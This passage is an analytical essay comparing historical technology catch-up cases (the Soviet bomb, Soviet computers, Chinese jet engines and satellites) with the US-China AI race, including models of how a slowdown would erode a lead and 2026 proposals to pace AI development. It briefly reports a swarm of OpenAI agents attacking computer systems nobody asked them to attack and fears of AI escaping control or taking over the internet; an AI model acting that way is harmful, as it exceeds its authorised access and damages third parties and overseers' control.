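Spying explains why the Soviet bomb came in 1949 instead of 1951. Without it, the physicists who forecast five or six years would have been about right, and Groves, who forecast 1960 or later, would still have been wrong.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. According to Wikiwand's *Joe 1*, he heard only thirteen days later that a hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times more powerful, might be possible. Physicists had discussed the idea since the war, but it had been a low priority while the United States had a monopoly.

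In October the government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Most of them argued that American restraint might set an example, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb first. Supporters of the weapon, including the physicist Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon, answered that the Soviet Union would build it anyway. Truman's advisers had just seen reassuring forecasts fail and were unwilling to rely on another. By one account, Truman asked only whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when told they could, said there was no choice. He announced the decision to go ahead on 31 January 1950.

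People who expected Soviet scientists to take a long time to build a bomb argued for relying on the American monopoly. After the scientists built one quickly, people cited their speed as a reason to race. In both periods, people paid little attention to Stimson's question of whether the Soviet effort depended on what Americans did.

The supporters were right that Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. A group that included Andrei Sakharov had started in 1948, before Truman decided, so an American refusal would not have prevented Soviet research. A refusal might have slowed the work or allowed an agreement not to test such bombs, but there is no way to know.

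The Soviet Union was nine months or three years behind the United States in testing a hydrogen bomb, depending on the definition. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* gives nine months, from the American test in November 1952 to a Soviet one in August 1953. The Soviet device was of a different type and had about a twenty-fifth of the explosive power. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb, the kind the Americans had used, in November 1955.

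### Britain, France and China

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and in September 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill "full collaboration" after the war (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944)). The agreement was so secret that Congress knew nothing about it. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing information about nuclear weapons with any country.

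Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, despite having people who had worked at Los Alamos. Britain was nearly bankrupt and could not give the bomb nearly as high a priority as Stalin had. The United States amended the McMahon Act and resumed full cooperation in July 1958, after Britain had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had frightened Washington. The act had probably delayed an ally's bomb by some years but had not prevented it.

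The table gives the dates of each country's first fission bomb (the type used in 1945) and first successful two-stage hydrogen bomb, along with its lag behind the United States.

| Country | Fission bomb | Lag in years | Hydrogen bomb | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.0 |
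| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | August 1968 | 15.8 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | June 1967 | 14.6 |

China had Soviet help for part of this time. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised it a sample bomb and technical data, and Soviet engineers helped design and equip a uranium plant at Lanzhou. In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to send the bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its advisers. China tested its first bomb four years later, using uranium from the Lanzhou plant.

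The Soviet withdrawal probably delayed China, since its engineers had to work out what they would have learned from the bomb and data they never received. But it came too late to take back the plant or the training. China then went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb in under three years, faster than any other country, and overtook France. Cutting off help seems to work much better before the follower has learned to continue alone.

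### The countries that never built a bomb

Bethe and Seitz applied their five-year forecast to the Soviet Union and also to France, China, Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina, possibly with its neighbours. France needed 14 years and China 18. Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina never built a bomb, though Sweden worked on one before giving it up and Switzerland studied one for decades.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine countries have them in 2026. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union. Germany, Japan, Canada and many other countries could have built bombs but did not.

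Bethe and Seitz estimated what a determined country could do, so Sweden's decision does not refute them. Forecasts like Kennedy's went wrong because many capable countries were not determined to build a bomb. The United States already protected its allies, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries without bombs access to civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections. Suppliers of nuclear equipment also agreed on export controls.

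Kennedy's forecast may even have helped prevent what he predicted, because fear of a world with 25 nuclear powers was a reason to negotiate the treaty. A forecast of catch-up that assumes nobody will act on it can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong.

However, the policy worked worst on governments that badly wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and left. China joined only in 1992, as McGuire noted on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, and the treaty let it keep its bombs. In AI, China looks more like the Soviet Union of 1945 than like Sweden, because it has the resources and the motive to catch up and has no American protection to lose.

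### How far the comparison with AI goes

Anyone forecasting Chinese AI could easily repeat Groves's mistake. He estimated how long the Soviet Union would take to duplicate the American programme with worse industry, but the Soviets needed only one working route to a bomb. Huawei's use of slower memory in half its AI chips is a similar workaround. Estimates of what China lacks are useful, but good Chinese models and full data centres should count as evidence against them, just as the Bitterfeld calcium should have counted against Groves's estimate in 1947.

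Chips also resemble the material for bombs, since a stolen model is as useless without chips as Fuchs's design was without plutonium. Proposals for AI limits often focus on chips for this reason.

But a monopoly on uranium was easier to break than one on EUV machines. Uranium is fairly common, and the Soviet Union could find it by sending out geologists, whereas China has to learn to make one of the most complicated machines in the world and keep making it reliably. Controls on chips could therefore work for much longer than controls on uranium did.

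The bomb was also closer to a fixed target than AI is. A few bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki were enough to make an attacker hesitate, so the Soviet Union gained a great deal by reaching the American level of 1945, even though American weapons had improved since. An AI model at last year's American level may be worth much less against this year's, for instance if one side uses AI to attack networks and the other uses it to defend them. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years, but a lead of that length would be enormous in AI.

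American AI companies also sell access to their models around the world, so customers abroad can learn from how the models behave. Nuclear weapons offered no such access. Inspectors can measure uranium and can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but a training run leaves no fallout to detect. No treaty can recall model weights once they are published.

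## Computers, jet engines and satellites

Computers and jet engines resemble AI chips more than the atomic bomb does. A country needs thousands of each, its factories have to make them reliably, and buyers expect better ones every few years.

### Soviet computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what to keep from the Soviet bloc. It was not based on a treaty, and every member had a veto. Members refused to sell the fastest computers and the equipment for making advanced chips, though companies could sell weaker computers under licence. CoCom lasted until 1994.

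Soviet engineers had their first computer running by about 1950 and produced some good original designs, but rival ministries built machines that could not run each other's programs. IBM solved that problem for its own customers in 1964 with System/360, a family of large and small computers that all ran the same software. In 1967 the Soviet government decided to build a compatible family with its Eastern European allies. Some prominent Soviet designers wanted to develop a Soviet machine instead.

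Copying IBM's System/360 would give the Soviet Union access to a huge library of IBM programs. Soviet agents smuggled a System/360 in through Poland, and engineers spent years working out how to reproduce it with Soviet components. Their first machines appeared in about 1972, seven years after IBM's first deliveries and two years after IBM had announced the next series. The American company RCA had announced computers that ran many System/360 programs within eight months of IBM's own announcement. RCA could buy American components, so the main Soviet obstacle was probably manufacturing rather than design.

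The Soviet bloc eventually made more than 15,000 of these mainframes, but each copy was based on a machine already on sale in the West. A copy of the PDP-11/45, an American minicomputer from 1972, went into production in 1983. If the performance available for the same money doubles every two years, a seven-year lag means an 11-fold gap in performance, and an 11-year lag means a 45-fold gap. The lag did not always grow, since East Germany was producing a clone of a 1985 American computer by 1990. The gap in quantity is clearer, with a common estimate of about 200,000 personal computers in the Soviet Union in 1987 and about 25 million in the United States.

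It is hard to say how much of this CoCom caused. Soviet planners rewarded factories for meeting output targets, so factories had little reason to make computers reliable or to repair them. British and French computer companies could buy American components and still fell behind IBM. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra blamed the Soviet decision to copy American computers, which he called America's greatest victory in the Cold War. The controls probably widened the gap by withholding chipmaking equipment, but the Soviet Union would very likely have fallen behind anyway.

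The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that export controls were costing the American economy about $9 billion a year, mostly in lost sales to friendly countries, whose companies disliked the licensing. American companies lost little business in the Soviet bloc, because it was a small market.

CoCom also depended on companies in every member country following its rules. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules and sold the Soviet Union the machines and controllers it needed.

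### A Chinese supercomputer in 2016

Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou, became the world's fastest in 2013 with 80,000 Intel processors. Its operators planned to triple its speed with newer Intel chips. In February 2015 BIS put the Guangzhou centre and three related organisations on the Entity List because it believed their machines were being used for nuclear weapons work. Intel could not get a licence for the upgrade.

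Sixteen months later another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. It had 40,960 processors, all designed in China, and ran at 93 petaflops (quadrillions of calculations per second), compared with 34 for Tianhe-2. Opponents of export controls often cite this as an example of a refusal that backfired.

BIS's refusal may have brought the TaihuLight project more money, but it did not start it. A laboratory in Wuxi had produced its first Sunway processor in 2006, and in 2011 a supercomputer using a later version ranked 14th in the world. TaihuLight's processor had 260 cores and a new design, which normally takes several years to develop, so the engineers must have been far along when BIS acted. The Wuxi centre that housed TaihuLight was not among the four organisations on the BIS list.

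Tianhe-2 better shows the effect of the refusal. The original plan was to upgrade it to about 100 petaflops in 2015. The National University of Defense Technology designed its own accelerator chip to replace Intel's, and the upgraded machine appeared in the June 2018 ranking at 61 petaflops. The refusal therefore seems to have delayed the project by around three years, and the upgraded machine still used Intel's ordinary processors.

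TaihuLight cost 1.8 billion yuan, or about $273 million. It was less capable than its ranking suggested because its processors were fast at arithmetic but had slow memory. On HPCG, a test that depends heavily on memory speed, it scored 0.37 petaflops in 2016, while the older Tianhe-2 scored 0.58.

The Sunway line had little commercial success. Its makers sold some servers and desktop computers, mostly to Chinese government customers, and a later Sunway processor went into another very large supercomputer in 2021. But most software ran on Intel's designs, and ordinary buyers had no reason to switch. In November 2017, China had more than 200 systems in the TOP500, and Intel supplied the processors for about 94% of the whole list. Intel therefore lost one prestigious order but kept the Chinese market, at least for the time being.

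A government can build a world-leading supercomputer without a competitive chip industry, because the machine needs only tens of thousands of chips and the government can accept a high price and a poor yield. Huawei is expected to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, more than 35 times the number used in the TaihuLight supercomputer, and AI developers want more than that.

### Chinese jet engines

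In a fighter engine, the gas leaving the combustion chamber is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades it drives. Manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal of metal, make tiny cooling holes in it and coat it. A small impurity or a hole of the wrong diameter can destroy the engine.

Britain once tried to help China make jet engines. In the 1970s Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to produce its Spey engine, according to *Powering Proliferation* by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues. The work was expected to take ten years but took about thirty. After the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, Western governments stopped most arms sales to China. China turned to Russia, which sold it engines and fighters and sent assembly lines and engineers.

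China's first modern domestic fighter engine, the WS-10, dates from the 1980s and drew on both Western and Russian technology. It was powering production fighters by about 2010. Gilli and Gilli cite reports that at one point these engines needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for engines in Russian aircraft. Work on a more powerful engine, the WS-15, began in the late 1990s. It is meant to let the J-20 stealth fighter fly faster than sound for long periods without burning extra fuel in an afterburner. A WS-15 exploded in a ground test in 2015. Gilli and Gilli put Chinese spending on fighter engines at about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015.

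#### Why the Gillis expected slow progress

Andrea and Mauro Gilli study military technology at a NATO college and a Swiss university. They wanted to explain why China had struggled to match the American F-22 fighter even though its hackers had stolen about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft. They argue that a follower gains from copying only if it already has most of the skills and equipment it needs and the leader's know-how spreads easily. They think both conditions held a century ago but that growing complexity has undermined them. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each can interfere with others in ways that only testing reveals.

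Much of what engineers learn from such testing never gets into a blueprint. It is tacit, meaning people gain it from experience and may be unable to write it down. It is also spread across an organisation. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a spy who recruits one of them gets a tiny fraction of the knowledge.

The Gillis' best examples are American. When the United States needed more Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in its nuclear warheads, it could not at first reproduce what it had made in the 1980s, because most of the experts had left and there were few records. Doing so took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped only six years earlier, would cost $10 billion.

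China's difficulties with stealth fighters contrast with Germany's success in copying HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships and matched the new design within three to five years. After about twenty years of work on stealth fighters, China was still behind.

#### Objections

The political scientist Robert Farley questions the comparison in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). Dreadnought combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of a battleship with only big guns before Britain launched one. Farley considers precision-guided weapons, which China has mastered, a better modern equivalent. He adds that many important weapons, including cruise missiles, are easy enough to obtain that most countries without them mainly lack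 the desire for them.

Two cases are also too few to isolate the effect of complexity. Germany in 1906 already had Krupp's steel and a very strong chemical industry, while China in the 1990s was a poor country with little experience of modern aircraft. A poor country might have taken twenty years to copy a battleship.

In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli argues that some production techniques take a long time to learn, however much a country wants them. He was responding to other political scientists, who had told the Gillis that a sufficiently determined government will find a way. China's experience with the Spey jet engine supports his argument. China wanted the engine and had Rolls-Royce's permission and machinery, but production still took three times as long as planned.

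#### What has happened since 2019

China has made more progress than a reader of the Gillis' article might have expected. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* estimates that J-20 production rose from about 20 a year in 2020 to about 120 in 2025, and that around 300 were in service by mid-2025. The United States bought fewer than 200 F-22s. China was also building about 100 J-16 fighters a year. Both types have two engines, so the two production lines need about 440 Chinese engines a year if every aircraft uses them.

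The J-20 first appeared in public with Chinese engines in 2021, according to Li's *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth* (2026). Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026) reports that the J-15T, a carrier-based fighter, has since switched from Russian engines too. Narayanan (2024), writing for the defence publisher Janes, judged that the long-standing gap in military engines had begun to narrow.

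But the WS-15 is still not clearly in regular service. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, identified WS-10 engines by the nozzles on two upgraded J-20s that rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026. He thinks the WS-15 may have problems, or the air force may consider the latest WS-10 good enough. Exovera's *China's Continuing Dependence on Russian Military Jet Engines* reports, based on trade data, that China was still importing Russian engines for larger aircraft in mid-2024.

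The Gillis were therefore right about the engine, but they underestimated the aircraft. They cited a warning that even the engine China was developing might be too weak to make the J-20 a viable air combat fighter. But China built hundreds of them with an older type of engine, and RUSI considers them a far greater threat to American air power than in 2020. The Chinese air force got a useful product without the best component, as Huawei did with slower memory.

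Western engine makers lost military orders that their governments would have blocked anyway, but they kept the Chinese airliner market. The C919, a Chinese rival to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737, relies on Western engines. Its maker planned to deliver up to 75 in 2025 but delivered 13, partly because of a two-month ban on engine exports, according to Asia News Network's *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* (2026).

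Russia chose to sell fighter engines to China, so its experience is a rough test of Huang's policy. China depended on those engines for about thirty years, and Russia earned a good deal from the sales. But the sales didn't stop China from developing its own engines, and Russian officials eventually complained that China had copied theirs. China stayed dependent for so long mainly because engines are hard to make, so selling AI chips would create similar dependence only if chips are as hard to make.

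China also depends partly on foreign tools. Holderness and colleagues found that its engine factories still imported their most complex cutting machines from countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy, much as SMIC relies on ASML.

### American satellites

After Chinese rockets carrying American-made satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, the manufacturers Hughes and Loral helped Chinese engineers work out why. Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles, so it moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's weapons list, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The change took effect in March 1999. A European satellite with even one listed American part then needed American permission to launch on a Chinese rocket, and the United States stopped granting it.

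European companies had most of the skills needed to do without American parts. Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, designed a version of its satellites that it believed was free of ITAR parts. A Chinese rocket launched the first one for a Hong Kong operator in 2005, and several more followed. But the satellites had apparently contained controlled parts, and the company dropped the line in 2013 after an American supplier, Aeroflex, agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports of components.

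China also developed its own large communications satellite, the DFH-4. The first, launched in 2006, failed to open its solar panels. The second, which China had sold to Nigeria, lost power in 2008 after 18 months in orbit, and China had to replace it. A third, for Venezuela, launched in October 2008 and worked for more than eleven years. China therefore took over nine years after the 1999 rule to get a large satellite of its own working, though it could buy from Europe during that time.

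The cost to American companies is disputed. One widely quoted figure is a fall in their market share from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, and another is a fall from 63% before the rule to a little over 40% afterwards. Part of the difference comes from whether people count orders, exports or revenue. The industry sold only about 20 large commercial satellites a year, so if five orders moved from American to European companies, the American share of orders would fall by 25 percentage points. The rule dates from 1999, so it can't explain all of a fall that began in 1995. The telecoms crash of 2000 also cut demand, and European manufacturers were merging and improving for reasons of their own.

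In a survey that the Commerce Department published in 2014, American space companies estimated that ITAR had cost them $1 billion to $2 billion in sales between 2009 and 2012. The companies were answering a direct question about the rule, but they wanted it loosened and so had good reason to blame it for orders they might have lost anyway. The rule most likely did real damage, but less than the largest falls in market share suggest.

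Congress allowed a reform in 2013, and in November 2014 most commercial satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce Department's list. Exports to China remained forbidden. Green (2025), in *Dual-Use Export Classifications*, reports that the number of American commercial satellites in orbit rose from 286 in 2016 to 4,741 in 2023. This increase is weak evidence of the reform's effect, because most of the new satellites belong to SpaceX's Starlink network, which SpaceX builds and launches itself in the United States.

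CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, an opinion article, argues that the satellite controls deprived the United States of its chance to lead without affecting its opponents' capabilities. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* finds that they delayed rivals but could not keep them out permanently, and that such controls work better when production is concentrated in a few places. China's early failures in orbit fit CSET's view better. Satellites were also hard for one country to control, since Europe could build complete ones, whereas nobody outside the American alliance system can replace ASML.

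### Which features make catching up fast or slow

The table adds the Soviet atomic bomb and German battleships to the cases above. Unless the table gives another starting point, times run from the leader's first product or, for satellites, from the 1999 rule.

| Case | Time to match the original target | Units needed | Had the leader moved on by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German battleships like Dreadnought | 3 to 5 years | A few dozen | Somewhat, but Germany kept up |
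| Soviet atomic bomb | 4 years | A few | Yes, though a few bombs were enough to deter |
| Soviet version of IBM's System/360 | 7 years | Thousands | Yes, to System/370 |
| Large Chinese communications satellites | 9 years | A few each year | Somewhat |
| Chinese supercomputer with home-designed processors | 10 years from the first Sunway chip to first place | 40,960 processors | No, but an American machine took first place two years later |
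| Chinese production of the Rolls-Royce Spey | About 30 years | Hundreds | Yes, by more than one generation |
| Chinese equivalent of the F-22's engine | More than 21 years since the F-22 entered service, and perhaps unfinished | Hundreds | Only slightly |

A country can reproduce a foreign technology more easily if it needs only a few units, because its government can then tolerate waste. The Soviet Union had plutonium for a bomb long before it had an efficient nuclear industry. Having a design to copy helps less than people tend to assume. China had the full design of the Spey jet engine and the Soviet Union had a working IBM System/360, but neither could manufacture its copy quickly.

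Tacit manufacturing skill seems to matter most. The two engines took longest, even though the F-22's engine, which China has been trying to match, has barely changed since 2005. Soviet engineers reproduced the System/360 fairly quickly, but American companies improved their computers so fast that the copy was already out of date when it came out.

Every case in the table was a state priority, so priority doesn't explain why some were fast and others slow. China cared about fighter engines at least as much as about supercomputers. Priority is probably necessary for catching up with a determined leader, but it can't replace years of practice.

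**AI models** share most features of the technologies that spread quickly. A developer needs to train a model only once. The Gillis' argument is also weaker for AI than for aircraft, because a stolen blueprint omits most of the know-how needed to build an aircraft, while a model's stolen weights are the finished product. Making the next model still takes tacit skill, and the frontier moves even faster than it did in computers. Followers should therefore reach last year's level quickly but rarely take the lead, and Chinese developers have followed this pattern.

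AI chips look much more like jet engines and Soviet computers. China needs millions of them, manufacturing yields depend on long practice, and Nvidia's products improve every year or two. The Soviet outcome is unlikely because China has a large commercial electronics industry, which the Soviet Union lacked, and Huawei designs good chips. But China will probably take much longer to match the American and Taiwanese chip industry in both quality and quantity than to match an American model. It may not need to match that industry if Chinese developers can manage with weaker chips, as China's air force did with weaker engines.

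These cases are a poor sample for calculating an average catch-up time. They are famous because a powerful country thought the technology important enough to withhold, a rival thought it important enough to pursue, and something dramatic followed. CEPA mentions that Turkey built a successful drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones. Hardly anyone writes about the countries that were also refused American drones and never built their own.

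## Whether the leader can afford to slow down

Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind American developers who were working at full speed. That record doesn't show what would happen if the Americans slowed down. People who expect China to press on either way disagree about whether the Americans should try it.

Some people conclude that slowing down would give up the lead and gain nothing. In September 2026 President Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI development, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Leavy (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Trump was right.

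The other group concludes that no lead will last, so the United States should negotiate limits while it still has one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks from AI very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the "US lead over China is nowhere near that long". He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to "buy time and signal seriousness to China", and he wants the government to try very hard for an international deal. If China insisted on racing, he would want the Americans to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

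Both conclusions require an assumption beyond the forecast. Lifland has to believe that Chinese leaders might respond to an American pause, because there would be nothing to negotiate if China would continue whatever the United States did. People who want to race have to believe that the winner will control what it builds. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticizes Dario Amodei for warning that AI could escape human control but assuming that it will obey governments when he discusses China.

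### How quickly a slowdown would use up the lead

A simple model helps to separate these beliefs. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *L* be the lead in months, *s* the leader's speed and *f* the follower's speed, where 1 means the leader's usual rate of progress. After *T* months the lead is

*L* − (*f* − *s*)*T*

When the leader and the follower both move at full speed, the lead stays constant, which is roughly what has happened since mid-2025. Suppose the lead is seven months and the leader halves its speed for a year. If the follower stays at full speed, the lead falls to one month (7 − 0.5 × 12).

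Now suppose that 60% of the follower's speed depends on the leader's advances, because the follower distils the leader's models or copies its methods. When the leader slows to half speed, the follower's speed falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and 4.6 months of the lead remain.

The second case favors the leader too much, because a follower seven months behind still has seven months of the leader's work to absorb. The table therefore includes a version in which the follower goes at full speed until it has absorbed that work. Another version adds tighter chip controls, which cut the speed the follower generates by itself by a quarter.

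| Assumption about the follower | Its speed | Lead after 12 months at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on the leader | 1 | 1 month |
| Depends on the leader for 60% of its speed | 0.7 | 4.6 months |
| The same, but notices only after seven months | 1, then 0.7 | 2.5 months |
| Depends on the leader for 60%, and faces tighter chip controls | 0.6 | 5.8 months |

A complete American pause would use up a seven-month lead in seven months if China's progress did not depend on American advances, and in 17.5 months if 60% of its speed depended on them. Nobody knows the true percentage. Z.ai's delay after American companies restricted distillation suggests it is above zero for some laboratories, but one late model is not enough evidence to estimate it.

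The model treats the United States as a single developer. If one American company slows down and its American rivals don't, the company loses ground but the country keeps its lead. A slowdown would therefore end the country's lead only if it covered most of the leading American companies, which is also when it would improve safety the most.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution teams would choose when competing to build AI. Each team has some capability *c* and picks a level of precautions *p* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *p* finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability *p* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". If *e* is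 1, a team considers another team's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, the leader's capability is higher by Δ, and both know it. The follower can accept defeat, which is worth *p*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can overtake by taking slightly fewer precautions than *p* − Δ, which is worth about *p* − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

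*p* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader will take precautions up to that limit, because more caution would lose it the race and less would add risk for no benefit. If Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 1, the leader takes precautions of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.5, it can take precautions of 0.4 and the chance falls to 60%. The leader can be more cautious when the follower minds losing less, so a leader that wants time for safety has a reason to make its victory less frightening to the follower.

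Surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race in the paper's model more dangerous. In one case, two teams have full enmity and their capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose precautions of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The chance rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because the leader then takes precautions equal to its lead, which averages one third. Teams that know they are almost level can win by being slightly less careful, so each keeps undercutting the other until hardly any precautions are left.

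This result is not a good reason for governments to stop testing each other's AI models. American and Chinese developers already know roughly where they stand, because they can use each other's products. The teams in the model also can't make agreements. In reality they can, and an agreement needs inspectors, who will learn something about capabilities while checking that both sides comply. The result is a better argument against publicising a narrow gap when there is no agreement.

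### What a lead bought in 2026

Project Glasswing is the clearest example of a developer using a lead for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. About nine weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

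Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but found less clear evidence of a practical gain in finding them. The defenders' head start over Chinese models was longer than nine weeks, because in July Kimi K3 still could not build the most serious attacks in the British and American tests.

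Defenders have used that time unevenly. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, although some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger does not show. A longer lead would help only if maintainers could work through the backlog.

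Glasswing was also a way to use a lead without giving up much of it. Anthropic restricted who could use the AI model but kept developing new ones at the same pace. The restriction also gave Chinese developers less to distil. In the model of the lead, it lowered *f* and did not change *s*.

### Amodei's proposals

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive asked for an actual slowdown (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

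He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

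Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" would now allow enough safety research to greatly reduce the risk.

Bauschard reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over China. So he also asked the American government not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes him as saying these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

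The plan depends on the controls because a lead of half a year is too short for a slowdown of a year or two, whereas the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic described in *2028* could be long enough. But Chinese companies can keep renting chips from existing data centres until February 2027, and the controls then need time to slow their next models. If the dangerous swarm is 6 to 12 months away, as Amodei feared in September, America would have to rely on its existing lead for most of the slowdown.

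*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. It proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve its successors.

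The fifth part of the proposal would let a government agency block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, notes that in September Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland prefers the caps. Judging whether a model is safe enough currently involves a lot of guesswork, and counting chips is easier than measuring risks.

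According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the November essay says that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. The essay supports the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. A week later, Amodei said he would back a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, and warned against the United States delaying alone, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. His conditional support conflicts less with the essay than it may seem to, because anyone who considers a pause infeasible probably doesn't expect that condition to be met.

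Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. This is a good reason to set the limits by law but a weaker reason to reject them, since a waiting period would bind the company with the strongest models at least as tightly as its competitors.

OpenAI has also moved toward slowing down, but without asking for a law. In an essay published hours after Amodei's, it disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, Parekh reports. It called for shared limits on capability but did not say who should enforce them.

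### What the delays cost

Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the later training run incorporates what researchers learn in that time, making the model better than it would have been.

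Waiting periods have a larger effect because they slow the research itself. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland expects that, if Anthropic continued it, the wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

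So the six-week delay uses up almost none of the American lead and gains almost no time. The legal waiting period is a more serious choice because, if the lead is still five or six months and China is unaffected, a delay of three and a half to five months would use up most of that lead. If China depends heavily on American models, the delay would also slow Chinese laboratories somewhat, and the United States would lose less of its lead.

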